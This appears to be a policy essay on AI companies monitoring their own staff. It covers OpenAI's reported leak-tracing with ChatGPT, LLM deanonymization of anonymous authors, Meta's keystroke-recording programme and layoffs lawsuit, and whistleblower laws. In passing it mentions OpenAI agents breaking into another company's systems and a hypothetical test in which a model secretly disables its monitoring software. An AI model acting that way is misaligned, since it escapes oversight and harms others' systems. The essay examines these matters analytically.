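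A reviewer checking an AI agent's session can usually do so without the researcher's name, because whether the agent did something that nobody asked for rarely depends on who was asking. The reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the request was sensible, original or loyal to the company. An AI company could appoint somebody like the gatekeeper in airlines' flight-data monitoring programs, perhaps from outside the research managers' chain of command, to contact the researcher when a session needs explaining.

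Removing names protects people less in a research team than in an airline. If only three people work on a topic, the request itself may identify who wrote it. A rule limiting how the company uses agent sessions therefore matters more than removing names. Such a rule would keep the sessions out of performance reviews, promotion decisions and the allocation of computing budgets. Manso's model suggests making this promise in advance and continuing to apply it to old records even if the policy later changes, as the FAA's rule on flight data does.

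The separation can't be complete, because people can misuse agents too. An employee might tell one to copy secret model files or attack another company. An AI company would need an exception for such cases, like the one in the aviation rules. An exception limited to sabotage and theft would leave nearly all researchers alone, but extending it to "misconduct" or "disloyalty" would bring back the unclear boundaries that worried Schauer. A company will be most tempted to widen it during leak investigations, such as OpenAI's use of ChatGPT to find leakers.

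Managers could still judge researchers by their bills without reading any of their AI sessions. A company needs some control over spending when one person can use $23,000 worth of AI in a day. But it could give each researcher a six-month budget and ask at the end what they had achieved with it, which would be close to Manso's pay scheme and to what the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Asking researchers to explain each expensive day would be closer to the scheme with the threat of dismissal.

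### What researchers in AI labs actually do

No published study appears to have measured whether these records lead researchers at AI companies to try fewer unusual ideas or ask their agents fewer awkward questions. The evidence for and against such an effect is equally indirect. The experiments with pay, the comparison of funders and people's behavior under other kinds of surveillance suggest a chilling effect. The evidence against one includes the participants who explored freely while software recorded everything they did.

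AI companies have the data to find out whether their researchers are becoming more cautious. OpenAI's measures of research output include lines of code changed and research experiments, but both could rise steeply even as researchers became more cautious, because agents also make safe experiments easier to run. Counting how many experiments fail and how many depart from a team's earlier work, which Azoulay and colleagues measured with keywords, would be more informative. If a company barred the use of agent sessions in performance reviews for some teams six months before others, it could see whether those teams began to try less conventional experiments. The study would itself require someone to analyse the sessions, so it would need the researchers' agreement and probably an outside team.

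Open disagreement from senior leaders shows little about whether junior researchers feel free to pursue unconventional work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the growing dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A senior person at OpenAI can therefore publicly criticise the direction of the whole industry, but a new employee who wants to spend $10,000 of agent time testing whether one of their manager's favourite projects is a dead end is in a very different position.

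## OpenAI's use of ChatGPT to find leakers

OpenAI reads its researchers' sessions with AI agents mainly to check on the agents. It reportedly also uses AI to find out which employees have been talking to journalists. In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that security staff give news stories that reveal the company's internal affairs to a special version of ChatGPT, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. ChatGPT looks for files and channels that contain the published information, then suggests possible sources by showing who had access to them.

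The article relies on one unnamed source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The Decoder includes no comment from the company. It mentions that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers complicated questions about company data and can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. OpenAI could therefore run such a search fairly easily, though that doesn't prove its security staff do.

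A chilling effect depends more on what employees believe about the tool than on how well it works. Employees also write a lot that the tool can search. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo cites former employees who said that everyone at OpenAI, then a company of 3,000 people, constantly used Slack to discuss their work. A search of Slack covers complaints and half-formed ideas as well as official business.

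### From a news story to a list of names

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news story contains three facts about an unreleased model. One comes from a test report that 400 employees have opened, one from a Slack channel with 150 members, and one from a budget that 60 people have seen. Perhaps only nine people had access to all three sources.

Investigators could always compare access lists in this way, but finding the right files was slow. Journalists paraphrase, so a search for an article's exact words may find nothing. A language model can search by meaning, and it can do this for every story rather than only the most damaging ones.

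The nine people on the list may all be innocent. Two other employees may each have supplied part of the story, or somebody may have overheard a fact at lunch.

Employees who know about the tool can protect themselves by not opening files they don't need, much as some Wikipedia readers may have avoided articles on car bombs. If they do, fewer people would read each safety test and notice any flaws. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens at OpenAI.

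### Why whistleblowers are exposed too

A whistleblower who warns the public about a dangerous model and a leaker who gives a trade secret to a rival both have to open a file, copy or remember its contents, and contact someone outside the company. Access records can show some of these steps but not why the person took them.

*AI's Potential Chilling Effect on Corporate Whistleblowing* (Luskin, 2024) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution think tank, who points out that whistleblowers have to download evidence at some point and that employers can easily detect this on their own networks. West thinks whistleblowers would have to use personal devices or burner phones, which would make it harder to pass on confidential documents. Luskin worked for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and describes no actual case of a company using AI to find one, so the article shows only that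 it is possible.

Some leaks of trade secrets are also warnings. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns the technique had raised. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the concerns were about the company's ability to monitor the model. Rivals would like to know about the technique, but the public has an interest in knowing whether OpenAI can still check what its models are doing. A search could suggest who had read about the technique, but somebody would still have to decide whether revealing it was wrong, and by then the company would already have a suspect's name.

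Because the tool as described starts from a news story, it would mainly find people who talk to the press. It would miss the most dangerous thefts, since a spy who copies model files for a foreign government doesn't normally call a reporter. OpenAI presumably has other ways of catching spies.

### Ten leakers among 10,000 staff

Even a tool that seems accurate can flag far more innocent people than leakers. At a hypothetical company where 10 of 10,000 employees have leaked something, software that flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 9 leakers and about 100 innocent people.

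| | Employees | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leakers | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | about 100 |

Only about one in twelve flagged employees is a leaker, but a manager who hears that the software catches 90% of leakers might assume that anyone it flags is 90% likely to be guilty. For half of the flagged employees to be leakers, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 innocent people.

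Interviews would help, but they might not clear enough innocent people. If investigators then cleared 90% of the innocent suspects and mistakenly cleared 10% of the leakers, about 8 leakers and 10 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and a company that fired them all would fire more innocent people than leakers.

The risk also grows with each search. If the company ran a search after each of 20 news stories a year, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of its innocent employees at least once. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone who opens many files will turn up in many searches. Safety researchers often need to see other teams' work, so they are more likely to be wrongly flagged than an engineer who works on one product.

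These false alarms do little to discourage leaking, since a leaker in the example still has a 90% chance of getting caught rather than 1%. They mainly give innocent people a reason to avoid anything that makes them look like leakers, such as reading widely or talking to outside experts.

OpenAI's tool may be much better or worse than this. It reportedly suggests people who had access to the leaked information rather than scoring every employee, and its error rate is not public.

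### Identifying anonymous authors

Some employees criticise their company anonymously, in online forums, staff surveys or open letters. If they reveal nothing from a restricted file, access records are little help in finding them, but their writing may be enough to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous people to other profiles using only text. A language model first picks out details that could help identify a person. The system then searches for people with similar details, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects doubtful matches.

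Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the internet, and it identified users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI interviews people. Few of its matches were wrong, and the work would have taken a dedicated human investigator hours. In another test, they split one person's Reddit history into two profiles to check whether the system could match them.

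An employer may have an easier task than the researchers did, because it has a limited list of suspects and years of writing under their names. But the method needs text with some personal detail, and a newspaper usually quotes an anonymous source for only a sentence or two. Someone who anonymously posts several paragraphs about an argument at work takes a much bigger risk. Changing the post's style would help only partly, because the details of the argument would remain. There is no public report that OpenAI has used such a method on its staff.

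### Exit agreements and dismissals in 2024

OpenAI's employees had reasons to fear speaking out long before The Information described the tool. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed. OpenAI then said it would not take away anyone's earned equity and released former employees from the promise.

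An agreement like this increases how much money an employee could lose by speaking out, and a leak-finding tool makes that loss more likely. If an employee has $2 million in shares at stake, for example, raising the chance of being identified from 2% to 20% increases the expected loss from $40,000 to $400,000. OpenAI's current staff no longer face that agreement, but anyone it fires still loses their salary and usually any shares they have not yet earned.

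In the best-known of its 2024 dismissals over alleged leaks, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak. According to Aschenbrenner's account, as relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the company's main stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, but it also told him that it had fired him rather than warning him because of the memo. Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times the dismissal was unrelated to the memo.

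In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, according to VentureBeat, and two were from Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signers asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, evidently because they thought it unsafe to use their names.

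In August 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, on a "chilling effect" among staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He also said the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If Kokotajlo was right, turning off the leak-finding tool would not by itself make OpenAI's researchers feel free to speak.

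### Secrets worth protecting

OpenAI has good reason to worry about theft. In April 2023 a hacker got into an online employee forum and took details of the company's AI technology, according to Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging an executives' meeting room. Someone who stole a model could also run it without OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's agents have already shown they can break into another company's systems.

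The public learned about the 2023 hack from the New York Times. OpenAI had kept it secret and did not think it threatened national security. Insiders said the company was badly prepared for attacks by countries such as China. A tool that traces news stories back to employees could help OpenAI find the people who reveal its security failures. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and leaks are one of the few ways around that.

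OpenAI could protect many of its secrets without exposing everyone who raises a safety concern. Someone independent of management could read each news story and approve a search for its source only if the story revealed technical secrets or private data. The article about Astra would still be a hard case, because describing the technique was part of explaining the danger.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

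On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

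The three gave different accounts of OpenAI's reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting it in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company thought he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. They add that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny being the source of the article about Astra.

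OpenAI insists that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Free Press Journal reports that the company suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

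OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing more secrets. No public account appears to link the ChatGPT tool to the case, and the dismissals would probably have frightened people even without the tool. But visible punishment can make monitoring more frightening, as with the arrests of foreign students. An employee who wasn't worried by the article in February had more reason to be in October.

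The case also involves the kind of unclear rules that worried Schauer. Like Aschenbrenner's dismissal, it was partly about what employees may tell outside researchers. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

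The letter is weak evidence of how many people were afraid. It says former colleagues were afraid to speak, but its writers had just lost their jobs and had a reason to portray the dismissals as harmful. The company's denial is equally weak evidence that nobody was afraid, because even a fair dismissal can frighten people who don't know why it happened.

### Open dissent in autumn 2026

Several people in AI companies did speak out that autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees supported some of Coxon's claims under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills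 all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that senior staff were more worried than junior ones.

This suggests that some Anthropic employees could speak very openly, but it reveals little about OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues published their criticism of OpenAI on 8 October, after losing their jobs.

The best evidence against a severe chill at OpenAI is a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including 394 from OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues' count. The OpenAI employees signed five months after The Information described the leak-finding tool, so the tool had not deterred them from political action.

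However, signing was probably fairly safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown in September, so in Daymude and colleagues' model, this kind of dissent seems to have been within the company's tolerance. On the conformity account, too, it would be easy to express a worry that many colleagues and a senior leader shared. Revealing that a particular model failed a particular test is much riskier, because a leak search could trace that kind of disclosure.

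Somebody apparently still took this kind of risk. The article about Astra appeared more than six months after The Information described the tool, so the tool had not stopped sensitive information about OpenAI's models from getting out. But the article came out a month before the three dismissals, so it can't show whether employees became more cautious after them.

People who resign have already given up the job they might have lost, and people who speak anonymously usually expect to remain unidentified. Neither group shows what silent employees would say if they felt safe, and neither does the number of news stories. If 30 employees would have talked to a journalist without the tool and only 5 do with it, the story may still appear, and readers won't know that the other 25 stayed silent.

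The loss matters more when few people know about a problem, because a fear that hundreds of employees share will probably reach the press even if most of them say nothing. If only three people have seen a fault, it may not reach the press, and those three are also the easiest to identify from the access records.

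## Meta's recording of its employees' computer use

In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began recording its American employees' work as they did it, whereas the search tool that OpenAI reportedly uses works on messages and files that staff have already saved. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes software that captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally takes screenshots. A record of keystrokes may preserve words that an employee typed but deleted instead of sending.

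Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and said it would use the recordings to train AI agents to do office work. According to the internal announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills like choosing from a dropdown menu. This reason is believable because Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, had already complained in 2024 that nobody had a pool of valuable data for training agents (Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*).

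On internal forums, employees asked how Meta would avoid recording their health and financial information, since the software could monitor their use of Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. When somebody asked how to opt out, he answered, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta did not run MCI in Europe, where privacy and labour laws are stricter. The company said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews.

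In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce. Employees learned about the recording and the job cuts at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which frightened them more.

### Protest, pauses and a data exposure

On 12 May, employees at several American offices found flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in restrooms. The flyers called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked people to sign an online petition, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Colleagues in Britain had started recruiting for a union. Tech Newsday's *Meta employees protest tracking software as layoffs loom* reports that staff had been complaining for months about the looming layoffs and new monitoring tools, on internal platforms and outside forums.

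More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition, which called on Meta to scrap the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the recordings to build AI that could replace them. Meta had announced that it would use the data to train agents to do office work, so a promise to use it only for that purpose could not reassure them.

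In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while they handled something sensitive. It also offered limited opt-outs to staff whose work was sensitive, according to HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026). The protesters replied that they wanted MCI gone "entirely, immediately, forever". A pause would help someone who needed to open a bank statement, but it would do less for someone who wanted to look up a labour lawyer, because frequent pauses could look suspicious if Meta kept a record of them.

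On 18 June Meta discovered that people across the company could open data they were not supposed to see. Staff dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix did not last, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. A security notice the following Monday said that 45,000 database tables had been exposed. According to documents seen by WIRED, the contents included private conversations, transcriptions, and "people and performance data" (*Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe, according to Tom's Hardware.

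Meta suspended MCI and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth, who had promised the data would be "tightly controlled", admitted the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, Futurism reports. Another executive said Meta would restart the programme only when it was confident in its data protection.

Two months later, in mid-September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it but indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. This suggests that Meta could have relied on volunteers from the start. Meta has not said how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it trained models on that data.

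### The layoffs lawsuit

On 13 July, twenty-six anonymous current and former employees sued Meta over the layoffs. All had recently taken or requested medical or family leave, or asked for adjustments for a disability. They claim that AI systems produced the layoff lists, and that many of the scores those systems used depended on activity that employees can't accumulate while on leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*.

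Finet writes in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias* that one of the alleged systems calculated productivity from keystrokes, mouse use, screen monitoring, browser history, messages and email. If so, Meta used records of everyday computer work to decide who kept their job.

Meta denies this in a sworn declaration that Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, made on 23 July. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes the declaration in detail.

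| What the workers allege | What Meta says under oath |
|---|---|
| AI systems selected people for the layoffs | AI selected nobody and did not help anyone make selections; business leaders applied criteria set in advance |
| Activity data, including keystrokes, fed productivity scores | Human resources staff and business leaders could not access MCI data, and MCI started after the selection was well under way |
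| Meta counted how much people used AI tools | AI use was not among the selection criteria |
| Scores penalised people for being on leave | Decision-makers could not see who had taken leave and applied the same criteria to everyone |

The dates partly support Meta. MCI started on 22 April and the layoffs followed on 20 May, so MCI could have supplied at most about four weeks of data for most employees. But Doan says only that some decisions were final by 22 April, which implies that Meta made others later. The alleged productivity scoring may also have used other monitoring software, so disproving the claim about MCI would not rule out the scoring.

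Doan's statement about access is harder to assess after the June exposure, when a Meta engineer said that anyone in the company had been able to open databases of MCI data. Both statements could be true if the exposure began after managers had finished choosing whom to lay off, or if Doan meant that managers had no authorised access. It is unclear when the exposure began. It made secondary use possible, but nobody has shown that a manager used the data in this way.

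Past performance ratings helped determine who lost their jobs, and CXM also points out that the declaration doesn't say whether employees' use of AI tools had affected those ratings. According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, Meta has denied elsewhere that it bases performance reviews on AI use. The workers allege that it does, and say that some people's scores fell sharply after a vacation.

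Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to issue an emergency order stopping the layoffs, mainly because back pay or damages could later make up for most of the workers' losses. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes his finding that the workers had raised "serious questions going to the merits". This means that their claims deserved a proper examination, not that he believed them.

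Orrick made a partial exception for four workers on visas that Meta sponsored, who would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He thought this harm was probably irreparable and ordered Meta to explain why it had chosen them for dismissal. Doan gave a reason for each, such as lower ratings than colleagues who stayed. For one worker, she added that Meta had kept 13 people from the same group who were on leave or had recently taken it. That is weak evidence of fair treatment unless Meta also discloses how many such people it dismissed.

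The judge said he could reconsider if either side produced evidence of "whether and how AI was used", according to Carrier Management (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that at a hearing on 24 August he was still unpersuaded that the workers were likely to succeed and leaned against ordering Meta to keep them on. No court has determined whether Meta used AI or activity data to choose anyone for the layoffs.

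### Checking a promise about purpose

Orrick observed that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened" and said he had to take Meta at its word because they had no evidence to rebut its account. According to Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*, he also wrote that they would need access to Meta's evidence during arbitration "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". Employees who want to know whether their employer has kept a promise about monitoring data also lack evidence, and they usually have no judge who can demand a sworn answer.

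The following example, with invented numbers, shows how little a person can learn from their own case. A company lays off 10% of its staff. If it secretly uses activity data, people who have been on leave face a 20% risk instead. Someone returning from leave thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is doing this, and then loses their job. The chance that it used the data is now

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 33%

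So the employee is more suspicious but still thinks the company probably kept its promise. Someone who returns from leave and keeps their job learns even less, since their estimate of the chance that the company broke its promise falls only from 20% to about 18%.

The company's full records would be far more informative. If 500 people had taken leave, an honest company would lay off about 50 of them, give or take perhaps 13 by chance, while one that used the data would lay off about 100. The difference could still have an innocent explanation, for example if many of the 500 worked in a department that the company closed, but it would be large enough that the company should have to explain it.

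This calculation can't be done for Meta using only the twenty-six plaintiffs, since they joined the lawsuit because they had taken leave or asked for adjustments. Meta laid off 8,000 people, so some who had been on leave would have lost their jobs under any system. The plaintiffs have asked for an independent audit that would examine what went into the selection, recalculate any scores without the effect of leave, and identify plaintiffs whose dismissal no longer made sense. The audit would be a good test because its results could support either side.

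Arbitration makes such a test less useful to other employees. Meta's employees agreed to settle disputes individually and privately, so one could prove that a system was biased and be unable to tell the others. Orrick suggested that the plaintiffs could ask for their audit in arbitration, but an audit that can't be published won't reassure the employees whose data Meta still has.

Meta's original promise was also narrow, covering performance reviews but not layoffs, leak investigations or disciplinary cases. Doan's declaration goes further, and it deserves more weight than a memo because lying under oath is a crime. But it came three months after the recording started in April, and only because people had sued, so employees initially had to decide what to type without that assurance.

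Meta could have made its promise easier to check by having an outside auditor keep the list of everyone who opened the recordings and publish how often managers appeared on it. Airlines have a similar safeguard, in which a gatekeeper controls who can link flight data to a crew. Meta could also have removed names before storing the recordings, since training an AI agent doesn't require them, although an image of someone's inbox would usually still show whose it was.

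### Why so many people signed

Within weeks of a mass layoff, 1,800 employees signed a petition against the monitoring, even though they knew that Meta was recording many of them. Some had already challenged Bosworth directly on internal forums. The protest is evidence against the idea that close monitoring silences a workforce by making people afraid to disagree with their employer.

The number of signers probably made signing safer. Suppose that signing is worth 5 units to each person, being punished would lose them 100, and the company would punish 20 signers at random. With 100 signatures, each signer has a 20% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 20, which is more than signing is worth. With 1,800, the chance is about 1% and the expected loss is about 1. Signing becomes worthwhile once there are more than 400 signatures, so a petition is much harder to start than to join. The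 flyers may have helped the petition get started, since someone can leave one by a vending machine without typing anything or giving a name.

The law may also have helped. The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects many American employees who act together over their working conditions. A petition about workplace monitoring fits that description much better than one engineer's criticism of a product.

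The subject of the complaint also mattered, because the recording affected people in every kind of job and gave them a common cause that a mistake in one team's product would not. Signers revealed no secrets and accused no particular manager of misconduct. On the conformity account, signing could feel like going along with the group, because the flyers and angry forum posts showed employees that many colleagues objected. Some people who expected to be laid off may have felt they had little to lose.

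The petition is therefore weak evidence about quieter kinds of dissent. The number of signers was about 2.3% of Meta's 78,865 employees before the layoffs, although the share was probably higher among the employees Meta recorded. Some of those who didn't sign presumably didn't mind the programme, and some may have been afraid to sign.

First-hand accounts of employees changing what they wrote or searched for are hard to find. The closest evidence is Bosworth's advice about personal email, which shows only what an executive thought cautious people should do. Employees who followed it could read the same email on their phones and would lose very little. The loss would be greater if they stopped asking an AI assistant basic questions or drafting objections to a manager's plan, but nobody appears to have measured either. Meta would have a reason to care, because agents that learn from unusually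 careful employees would learn an unnatural way of working.

The recording evidently did not stop all error reporting. The public learned about the data exposure partly because a Meta engineer said that the databases were open to everyone. Reporting that fault was safer than claiming that managers had misused the data, because the company also wanted to fix it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have asked current and former employees to come forward if they know how Meta used AI in the layoffs. Anyone who does so could be easy to identify, since perhaps only a handful of people know how Meta chose whom to lay off.

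## Whistleblower protection for AI company staff

Anyone who tells the lawyers suing Meta how the company chose whom to lay off may need whistleblower protection. Whistleblower laws mainly forbid retaliation for a disclosure, which helps people once their employer knows what they did. People who are still deciding whether to report something also want to know how likely their employer is to find out.

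In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco finds a test in which a model secretly disabled the software monitoring it. The company's published safety report omits the test and calls the risk low. The evidence exists only on company systems, and the researcher can report it only with a work laptop and account, both of which keep logs.

### California's SB 53

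California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the example almost certainly qualifies. A product engineer who happened to open the same test file probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. An older California law still protects an engineer who reports a violation, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

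Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
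- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would not qualify.

Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. This suits the researcher better because one hidden test may not show that a catastrophe is foreseeable. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke these rules. The company could respond that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, or that it left the test out for security reasons, though it normally has to describe and justify such redactions.

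California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or other covered employees who can act on them. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Companies may not adopt or enforce any rule or contract that prevents the protected disclosures. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from contacting the attorney general, but SB 53 does not prohibit contracts that forbid talking to the press.

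Large developers must also offer a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. The statute doesn't specify who should run this channel, whether the company may log who opens it, or whether security staff may try to work out who wrote a report. If an employee uses a monitored work laptop, it may record who filled in the form even if the form doesn't ask for a name. Each time the employee checks for a monthly update, the laptop may log that too.

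Covered employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which is safer because the employer doesn't run it. A call from home on a personal phone leaves no trace on the company's systems. But the researcher in the example has no personal phone, and even a caller with one would leave a record by reopening the test file to check the details.

SB 53 is much stronger once a company has punished somebody. The employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can quickly order a temporary remedy if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant the remedy, which differs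 sharply from the Supreme Court's approach in Laird v. Tatum. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits SB 53 with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The law requires companies to display a notice of these rights at work or send one every year. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to large developers that break the transparency rules, not to retaliation. There are no public figures yet on how often staff use the law, because the attorney general's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

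### Article 87 and the European directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, a single sentence reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This protection became automatic on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before then, people who reported infringements had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

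The directive covers more people than SB 53 does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it protects employees, part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, so the product engineer would qualify as well as the safety researcher. However, not every member state fully meets the directive's requirements, and some may be slow to add the AI Act, according to the same site.

The directive also does more to protect the reporter's identity. Internal channels must be secure enough that unauthorised staff can't learn who made a report. A reporting form whose logs the security team can read would probably break this rule. People who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity without consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court case. But each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, and even if a report is kept confidential,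 the laptop still has a record that the researcher opened the test file.

The researcher can report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models. Its online tool encrypts reports, and few officials can read them. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives a substantive response within three months. This avoids the problem of a company-run channel, but the researcher would still need a device the company doesn't monitor.

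If the company finds out and punishes the researcher, the directive requires the company to prove that it had another reason. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect somebody who goes to the press, for example when officials have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

The researcher must also have an infringement of the AI Act to report. Hiding a serious result could qualify, because developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. But the Act exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a company might try to claim this exemption for an unreleased model.

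Location is a bigger obstacle, because most employees of the leading American AI companies work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to EU authorities, but would probably struggle to enforce a European ban on retaliation against an American employer.

### The proposed federal law

Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in committee. At the beginning of August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is not about whistleblowers. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

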